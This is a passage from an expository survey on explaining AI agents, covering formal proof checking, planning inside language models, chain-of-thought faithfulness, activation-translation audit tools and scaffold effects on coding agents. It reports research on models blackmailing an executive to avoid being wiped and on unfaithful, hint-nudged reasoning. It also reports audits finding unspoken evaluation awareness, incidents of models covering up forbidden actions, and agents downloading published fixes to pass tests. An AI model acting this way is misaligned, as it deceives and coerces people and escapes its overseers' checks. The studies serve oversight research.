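DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the scaffold, describes a shared tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, which let many agents work on different branches at once. The platform also tracked which theorems depended on which others. Splitting a proof into lemmas that are checked separately helps because the agent can retry only the ones that fail. If a proof needs 100 lemmas and a model proves each correctly 90% of the time, it would get all 100 right in only about one of every 38,000 attempts at the whole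 proof. With separate checks and retries, it would need about 111 attempts at individual lemmas on average.

That calculation assumes someone has already chosen the right 100 lemmas. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the central ideas came from Andrew Wiles and other mathematicians, and the agents had to turn them into complete formal arguments. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work, called the formal proof an extraordinary achievement in formalisation. But he said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

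### What a proof checker guarantees

A correctly working proof checker is an ideal selector in that it never accepts a wrong proof, so taking more samples cannot lead the agent to return one. It also makes the model's confident mistakes harmless. The agents in the Fermat project could propose false lemmas, but the checker would keep them out of the finished proof.

A proof checker gives little help in finding a proof, because a rejection doesn't show whether the attempt was one step from success or entirely on the wrong track. FunSearch needs a score that rises as programs improve, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from its scope because it was unclear how to provide such a score for proofs. Splitting a theorem into lemmas gives an agent more informative feedback, but the model or a person still has to think of the lemmas.

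The guarantee also covers only the formal statement. If someone translates a question into Lean incorrectly, the checker may certify an answer to a different question. Experts therefore translated the non-geometry problems of the 2024 IMO by hand for DeepMind's AlphaProof, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to translate correctly because its statement is short and uses only whole numbers and powers.

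Finally, the checker can contain errors. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. AlphaGeometry's engine had a similar problem. Duan and colleagues found that one of its 25 published proofs assumes without proof that three points lie on a line, which reduces the count to 24. As with a reward model, more attempts give an agent more chances to run into such an error.

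### Why a proof does not explain its discovery

A checked proof is a *certificate*, a record that lets anyone confirm an answer without trusting whoever produced it. A readable certificate can also explain why the answer is right. AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 IMO problem never used one of the premises, so it also proved a more general theorem. Certificates from Wu's method are harder to learn from because they consist of algebra that *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) describes as "of limited interest to human readers".

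Programs can be informative in the same way. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read a program that FunSearch had written for a problem related to cap sets and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the next search to symmetric solutions and got a better result. They learned something about the mathematics from the code, but not why the model had written it.

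The final proof or program usually omits the evidence needed to explain how it was found. AlphaGeometry deletes unnecessary added points, and its proof does not list the constructions that failed. A geometry proof with one added midpoint would look the same whether the midpoint came from a trained model, a hand-written rule or a random draw. If the midpoint was drawn at random, the full explanation is that the system tried thousands of points and the engine identified a useful one. An explanation of AlphaGeometry's discovery would also have to include why the network ranked that midpoint highly.

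Replacing the proposer shows how much there is to explain inside the network. If random points solve a problem with the same engine and budget, the details of the model's computation matter little to the agent's success on it. There is much more to explain for Erdős problem 1196, where ChatGPT came up with a strategy that specialists had not expected. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an agent that later converted the proof into 3,988 lines of Lean, divided into 44 parts. The Lean code establishes that the argument is correct but contains no evidence about how ChatGPT came up with the strategy.

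## Language-model reasoning in activations and in written text

Even a language model with no scaffold runs in a loop, because one forward pass produces only a probability for each possible next token. A few lines of code draw one token from those probabilities, add it to the text and run the network on the longer text. The loop ends when the code draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

Developers control how random the draw is with a number called the temperature, T. The code raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.6 changes them to 0.80 and 0.20. As the temperature approaches zero, the code almost always picks the most likely token, but it still generates text in a loop.

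Each pass can also read activations from earlier positions in the text, but the network could recompute them from the text, so the sampled token is the only new information that one pass gives the next. An unlikely token sampled early in an answer can change everything after it, and an explanation of the final pass leaves out how earlier samples led to that point.

The path can be long in *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) gave ten hard mathematics questions to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and its responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The researchers argue that methods designed for a single pass are too fine-grained for a model that reads its own output.

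Even an exact explanation of how the network's last pass wrote an answer may explain very little about why the model chose it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked a model whether to interview a job candidate. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a decision not to interview 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect of its own because earlier sentences had already determined the decision.

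### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models make some decisions in their forward passes before the text reveals them. In a well-known example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen "rabbit" on reaching the last word, or chosen it earlier and written the line to fit.

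To find out, the researchers trained a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reproduces the output of the feed-forward layers using a few active features. They traced which features contributed to "rabbit" and then altered those features in the original model. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison.

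In 25 other poems, the researchers added features for a new word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may miss some plans. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

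Later studies disagree about how common this planning is, partly because they define it differently. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the preceding words so that they lead up to it.

A language model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because "accountant" comes next. In the open Qwen-3 models, features for "accountant" are active before the article, and switching them off makes "an" less likely. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently got such articles right. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had similar features, and amplifying those features corrected many of the models' mistakes.

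Rhymes gave weaker results. The Qwen-3 models usually began the second line with little planning and looked back for the rhyme near the end of that line. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which met the first condition. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, so these models did not clearly meet the second condition.

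Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single token, using the average difference between activations on lines with different rhymes. This changed the rhyme in nearly all the models, and they call such planning universal. But the steering worked most consistently at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is much like changing the word itself, so a model that looks up the word only when it needs a rhyme would respond the same way.

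In their other, more direct test, they gave the models the second lines the models had written, without the first line or the final word, and had them finish each line again. The models returned to the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the earlier words in the line did lead towards it. A shared theme could explain part of this, since a first line ending in "night" will often be followed by one that mentions the moon and ends in "light".

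*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can find information at a position where the model does not use it. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then used activation patching, replacing activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Patching at the line break redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of samples. In the other models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, it had almost no effect, though patching the rhyming word itself worked well.

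The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. Patching only the information these heads carry along this route changed the rhyme in 57% of samples.

A model can also plan in one task and improvise in another. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" influenced the output only immediately before that word. But when the model wrote code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, features for the index "1" were active eight tokens before it appeared. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket early and produced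 a program that failed its test.

The planning in these experiments extends from one word to one line ahead, much as Leela's policy network looks a few moves ahead. A mathematical argument of 4,000 tokens is much longer, and the model can write down intermediate results and read them back as it works.

### Measuring what a written step contributes

Written reasoning might only accompany an answer that the network has already chosen. To test whether a sentence changes the answer, Bogdan and colleagues rerun the model from that point many times:

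1. They cut the response just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times and record the final answers.
2. They do the same from just after the sentence.
3. They discard the reruns from step 1 in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a similar meaning.
4. They compute the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers.

Suppose a model answers correctly in 80% of reruns that include a sentence and 30% of those that replace it, and its wrong answer is always the same. The sentence's importance is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.2), or 0.58 nats.

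In one of their problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In the reruns, the expected accuracy fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model started to convert the number to decimal instead.

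An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. It misses the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model has not yet done the conversion that the sentence leads to. Across all the responses, sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher on the rerun measure than sentences that performed calculations. This is to be expected, because once the model has chosen a method, most reruns will carry out the same calculations.

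The researchers compared these results with an experiment inside the network. They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The two measures were positively correlated for 19 of 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some difference is expected, since blocking attention measures direct effects and rerunning also includes indirect ones.

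Rerunning takes a lot of compute. A response of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations at 100 reruns per sentence. If each continuation regenerates half of the response on average, the model writes about 30 million tokens to explain one answer. The evidence also comes from only ten questions, which the researchers chose because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. On questions that the model always gets right, hardly any single sentence could change the answer.

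### Stated motives and stated plans

A model may also repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the text. They call the number of attempts the sentence's *resilience* and measure the sentence's importance using only reruns in which the idea never returns.

They applied this to an invented scenario in which a language-model agent manages a company's email. The agent reads that an executive will wipe it at five o'clock, and that the same executive is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. Their written reasoning often includes sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes before other ethical considerations.

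In four reasoning models, the self-preservation sentences were the easiest kind to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, where 0.002 corresponds to a shift from 50% to about 53% in a choice between two outcomes. Sentences that formed the plan to blackmail the executive were harder to remove and had larger effects.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival probably did not drive the blackmail, but they do not claim to have shown that the models lacked a survival motive. Deleting a statement leaves the email about the wipe in the prompt, and that email could still influence the model through its activations.

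The effect of a replacement sentence also depends on its source. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or other runs barely changed the outcome. Sentences similar in meaning that the model itself generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. Earlier experiments that edited written reasoning by hand may therefore have underestimated how much that reasoning affects what a model does.

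### When the text leaves out the cause

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reports what led to the answer. The reasoning can influence an answer without being faithful, as an experiment with misleading hints shows.

Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each question, they found a response that gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the first part of its written reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. The method is similar to activation patching, but it transfers sentences instead of activations.

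The copied text made the professor's answer more likely, even though the model could no longer see the hint. The effect usually grew with each added sentence, and no single false statement accounted for it. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall. For example, the model wrote "Wait", which often begins a correction, 30% less frequently when it had seen the hint. The researchers call this nudged reasoning. A reader would not learn from the text that the professor's opinion had influenced the model.

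The interview experiment shows a similar pattern. The researchers kept each résumé the same and changed only the candidate's name, which suggested a different ethnicity and gender. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning, but the name changed how often the model wrote particular sentences, such as that the candidate was overqualified. These differences statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the relationship was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The figure comes from a regression rather than an intervention, so some sentences may reflect a decision already forming in the activations.

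A model can also invent an explanation after it has answered, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had reached 95. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. But inside the network, one set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and the model combined the two.

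The model can compute the sum in a single forward pass, so it did not need to write anything down. The binary-digit problem took several steps, and the rerun experiment shows that the text contributed to the answer. Macar and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) for the general point that written reasoning is more informative when a task requires more computation than one pass can perform. The model then has to write down intermediate results to use them.

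The more reasoning a model can do in its activations, the less it needs to write out. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Newer models may therefore not need to write out their reasoning on tasks where older models did.

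### The case for plans in plain language

These findings bear on an argument that language agents are unusually easy to explain. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pointed out that such agents store their goals as text that people can read. An agent acts as though it had desires and beliefs, and plans to satisfy the desires in light of the beliefs. People can therefore predict it with folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining actions by what someone wants and believes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini include uninterpretability among three alignment problems that this design helps to solve. They emphasise that agents need only behave as though they had beliefs and desires for the argument to work.

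The argument is strong when the scaffold uses the text to guide the agent's actions. If the controller copies a stored plan into every prompt, a user can read the plan, edit it and see whether the agent's actions change. Nobody can do this with the lists of activations in MuZero's search tree. But the user also has to know how the scaffold uses the text, because a file labelled "goals" doesn't explain the agent's actions if the controller never includes it in the model's prompt.

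One reply is that an agent's written reasoning can be wrong about what caused its behavior, so a folk-psychological explanation based on that reasoning can be partly wrong too. Someone who read the agent's reasoning in the blackmail experiment would probably say that it wanted to survive and therefore planned to threaten the executive. The written plan affected the agent's actions, but the written desire had almost no measurable effect. In the interview experiment, a reader could often predict the decision from the text, but would attribute it to the candidate's qualifications and miss the influence of the name.

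An agent's plain-language plans are most useful for predicting what it will do next. They are weaker evidence of why the network chose one plan over another, because the text may omit causes in the forward passes that produced it.

### Reading activations during audits and agent runs

Developers have begun to look for those causes by reading models' activations during testing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called Anthropic's study of *evaluation awareness* in Claude Sonnet 4.5 an influential example of this. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

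A newer tool translates activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the error

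‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A good description must therefore contain much of the information in the activation. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary text summaries, then penalised the first copy for drifting too far from that style. They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break in the carrot couplet mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the model's most common endings, though the steering succeeded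 only about half the time.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it never wrote this. Nobody can check such a belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements varied as expected. The tool detected evaluation awareness more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the tool found unwritten reasoning about how the model's work would be graded during training.

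The tool also helped to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the transcript showed only a sudden switch to Russian, but the tool's descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. They suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

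The descriptions can contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king the passage never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. They therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them with other methods, such as searching the training data.

This may also explain why evidence on the usefulness of such tools is mixed. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not improve predictions of a model's behaviour. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the translation tool identified the root cause more often than agents without it. An investigator can follow up a vague but correct lead with further experiments before reaching a conclusion, which someone making a one-off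 prediction cannot do.

Translating every activation in a long run would take a lot of computation. If each description is 150 tokens long, translating the activation at every token of a 4,208-token response takes about 630,000 extra forward passes. The Jacobian lens takes less computation, using one fixed linear map per layer to show which concepts an activation represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

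In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus towards such practical uses. The team now helps investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model's activations represented when it acted, or on what in its context led to the decision. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

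## Changing the scaffold while keeping the model

A tool-using agent runs a model's text-generating loop inside a larger loop of prompts, commands and results. Developers can replace all the code that controls this larger loop while keeping the same model, so language-model agents are well suited to measuring what a controller contributes. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because researchers can score the agents' work automatically by running tests.

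### One cycle of a tool-using agent

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small scaffold whose parts they could switch on and off. The table follows one cycle of such an agent. The table's last column lists decisions that the code makes and that usually don't appear in the model's prompt.

| Step | What happens | Hidden from the model |
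|---|---|---|
| Assemble | The code joins the instructions, tool descriptions, task, current plan and history | What it left out |
| Generate | The model writes some reasoning and a tool call | Temperature, maximum length of a response |
| Parse | The code extracts the tool's name and arguments | Which slightly different formats it would accept |
| Run | The code checks that the action is allowed and carries it out | Permission rules, time limits |
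| Record | The code adds the output or error message to the history | How much of a long output to keep |
| Trim | The code shortens or summarises old parts of the history | The length at which trimming starts |
| Retry or stop | The code adds a reminder after repeated identical calls, or ends the run | Limits on repeats, steps and time |

In Fan and colleagues' scaffold, the checks block any path outside the project folder and any edit to a file that the model has not yet read. After an edit to a Python file, the code looks for errors such as undefined names and appends them to the result. When the history exceeds one threshold, the code trims it by replacing long tool outputs in the middle with short stubs. If the history still exceeds a second threshold, a separate call to the same model summarises the oldest events, and later prompts contain the summary instead of those events.

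A hidden setting in the scaffold can end a run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 tokens and did not ask the model to continue if it reached the limit. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of 447 runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code also cut off long responses, but then prompted the model to continue. Someone studying only the network's last forward pass could not explain why one of these OpenCode runs ended, because the scaffold's code had stopped the model in the middle of its reasoning.

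It is less clear how many tasks failed because of the cut-off. Liu and Han reran 41 of the failed tasks with and without a prompt to continue. The average pass rate was 63% with the prompt and 59% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the new runs never needed the prompt.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) found large scaffold effects in data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on a range of benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another at about a hundredth of the cost.

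To compare the influence of scaffolds and models, they first fitted the formula

logit(accuracy) = β · log(price) + benchmark effect

The logit of an accuracy is its log odds, and the benchmark effect allows for some benchmarks being harder than others. This formula had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so it accounted for about half of the variation in the results. The researchers then refitted it twice, once with an extra term for each model and once with an extra term for each scaffold instead. The scaffold terms improved the fit more than the model terms did.

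This ranking depends heavily on the sample. The leaderboard covers few scaffolds, and most of them ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate a scaffold's effect from its benchmark's. Nearly every comparison is with the same general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes each action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues note that many scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their own benchmarks too closely to do well elsewhere. The share of variation attributed to models depends on which models are included, since adding several very weak ones would raise it even if the scaffolds stayed the same.

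*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found much smaller effects on accuracy. The study tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three scaffolds on the same 50 terminal tasks.

| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen | Solved, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
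| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For each model, the pass rates differ by at most eight points, or four tasks, while token use differs about 40-fold.

Both findings can hold because Gundlach and colleagues measured accuracy relative to price. Suppose accuracy usually rises by 0.5 logits when price increases tenfold. A scaffold that costs 40 times as much as its rival should then score 0.8 logits higher, or 69% if the rival scores 50%. If both score 50%, the formula needs a large scaffold term to account for the missing 19 points, even though changing the scaffold did not change accuracy.

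The 40-fold figure is probably too high. Goose's total with Qwen averages roughly 750 tokens per turn. Liu and Han measured about 1,400 tokens in the first call of mini-SWE-agent, which has unusually short instructions, and every later call resends the history. Goose's total therefore probably leaves out much of the repeated text. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because Goose does report a total, but they also list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap.

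Liu and Han found smaller differences in cost, from under 10% with some models to a factor of three or four with another. The cost also depended on how the model behaved in each scaffold. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions.

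### Comparing a swap with a rerun

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, because the model's sampling is random. A difference between two scaffolds means little unless it exceeds this variation. Liu and Han therefore also reran the same agents with nothing changed. The table gives median results for 45 hard bug-fixing tasks. The last column shows how similar the sets of edited files were, where 1 means identical.

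| Changed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome | Similarity of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| Scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
| Model | 26% | 0.74 |

Changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same agent. This is good evidence that, among these three mature scaffolds, the network largely determines which tasks the agent solves and which files it edits. The scaffold may still have small effects, which 45 tasks are too few to detect reliably. On a set of 447 tasks, eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds ruled out a difference of more than five points.

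In one exception, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. In the other, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, but by less than two on the larger set. As in the earlier two-by-two example, these effects depend on the combination of model and scaffold.

Evaluators have also found little benefit from elaborate scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products on long tasks with the scaffolds METR normally uses to test AI agents. These are ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has the model rate them. When METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5.

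*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger gaps outside coding, on questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. With Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst of three scaffolds differed by 28 points on the harder questions when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. Some of the gap may come from the tools, since the simple loop had a web browser while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool. Starace also left the models' reasoning mode off, which may have made the planning scaffolds more useful.

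### Whether the gap narrows as models improve

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten models in mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode. On bug fixes, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. But among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest. When writing whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. A model has to be good enough to use the extra tools, but a very good model may not need them on easier tasks.

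Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long inputs, the best scaffold raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 0% to 38.5%, but raised that of the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol only from 60% to 68%. However, one scaffold lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on finding equivalent programs from 44% to 0%. Before the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results went against this. Among the Claude models, the strongest gained the most from planning scaffolds on the harder questions.

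*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five scaffolds on small models and found that the trend with model size also depended on which scaffolds it used as the baseline. The data were consistent with the gap between the best and worst scaffold either widening or narrowing as models grew.

Longer context windows, which let a model process more text at once, may explain some of the narrowing. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports that changing how a scaffold managed its context raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the window held only 20,480 tokens. With a wide window, the results were close. Fan and colleagues found that trimming the agent's history helps mainly by keeping it from overflowing the window, which lets the agent keep working without changing its behaviour much. Trimming can do harm when space is plentiful. In Hu and colleagues'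 program-writing tests, it lowered the strongest Qwen model's score by 4.9 points, probably because it removed details the model needed later.

### Access, information and choices

A scaffold can have a large effect on scores without doing any reasoning. For example, a coding agent cannot repair anything without access to a computer, but the terminal that provides this access does no planning. Separating three things that a scaffold can provide helps to identify what it contributes to a decision.

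*Access* is what the scaffold lets the model use, such as a terminal or the internet. Removing the terminal made little difference to Claude Opus 5, which solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks with file-editing tools but no terminal, compared with 35 or 36 with both. Internet access had a clearer effect. Before Liu and Han blocked it, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 runs. Of the scored runs that did so, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The tasks may have differed between the two groups, but a downloaded fix can clearly raise a score without any reasoning in the scaffold. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

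*Information* changes what the model knows when it chooses. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code search for a better scaffold by repeatedly rewriting one after reading the code, scores and traces of earlier versions. On a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, the first six versions changed the prompt, the rules for finishing or the handling of terminal output, and all did worse than the original. The seventh, which was the best so far, left those parts alone and ran one command before the model's first turn to list the available files, programming languages and memory.

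The resulting scaffold scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built scaffold it started from. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 33.7%. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so these gains may be overstated, and the gain with Opus amounts to fewer than two tasks. The added list saves the model a few exploratory commands, but the model still has to work out what to do with it.

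A *choice* selects among things the agent could do. Triframe makes choices, because its code runs only the action that the model rated highest. This is best-of-n sampling applied to each action, with the same model proposing and rating the options. An evaluator could measure what these choices contribute by having the code pick at random from the same proposed actions.

Some scaffolds do part of the reasoning in ordinary code. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), an AI system built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks by 27.5 points, from 48.8%. On BigToM, which asks what characters in short stories believe, the scaffold reached nearly 100% by turning a reliable shortcut into fixed steps. Explaining those answers requires reading the shortcut in the code. On tasks where the reasoning was harder to reduce to fixed steps, the automatic method did less well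 than a human-designed scaffold.

A loop can also be essential to a computation even if its code makes no interesting choices. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, trained models on the traces of agents whose scaffolds called the same kind of model many times and kept information between calls. The trained models performed much worse than the agents. The researchers argue that repeated calls with a memory let an agent compute what the model cannot compute alone. A larger model, an easier task or longer written reasoning can close the gap. An explanation of such an agent has to include how the scaffold connects one call to the next, even if the scaffold contains no plan.

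### Models trained inside their own scaffold

The model is harder to separate from the scaffold when developers train the model on an agent's work. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested models trained on traces from the scaffold OpenHands. The table gives the percentage of bug-fixing tasks that two of them solved, each below the untrained model it came from.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
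|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

SWE-Lego did worse in OpenCode than its untrained version because OpenCode's parser could not read most of its tool calls. The model may have chosen sensible actions that the parser failed to recognise. Nebius lost 29 points in mini-SWE-agent, where the parser was not the reported problem. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to planning habits the models learned from one scaffold, such as when to stop exploring and start editing.

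They argue that training causes this dependence, since the untrained models' scores vary less across scaffolds. The scores do vary less in percentage points, but not consistently less in proportion. In mini-SWE-agent, untrained Qwen3-32B keeps only 28% of its OpenHands score, while SWE-Lego keeps 71% of its own. Training therefore adds some sensitivities, such as the incompatible tool calls, but the models were already sensitive to the scaffold in other ways.

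Developers can also improve the model and scaffold together. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system in which a model learns to solve tasks and edit its own scaffold in the same training loop. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could gain an advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, though they cannot tell from their data whether this happens. Liu and Han's results suggest that any such advantage is small for bug fixing. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about two points, which could be due to chance.

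A model can score similarly in two scaffolds but behave differently. METR found that GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help to a user, although the tests were automated and had no user. An interpretability researcher who gives a model a question without the scaffold may therefore miss habits that appear only with that scaffold's instructions and tool formats. The probe for invented web actions was also sensitive to the prompt's layout.

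Researchers can reduce this problem by running their experiments on complete prompts recorded from the scaffold in which the model will work. Repeating the experiments with prompts from a second scaffold would show whether a mechanism is part of how the model generally solves the task or depends on the format it learned in training. This matters even if the scaffold makes no choices, because the network may have learned in training to rely on what that scaffold provides.

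## Explanations built from search trees and agent logs

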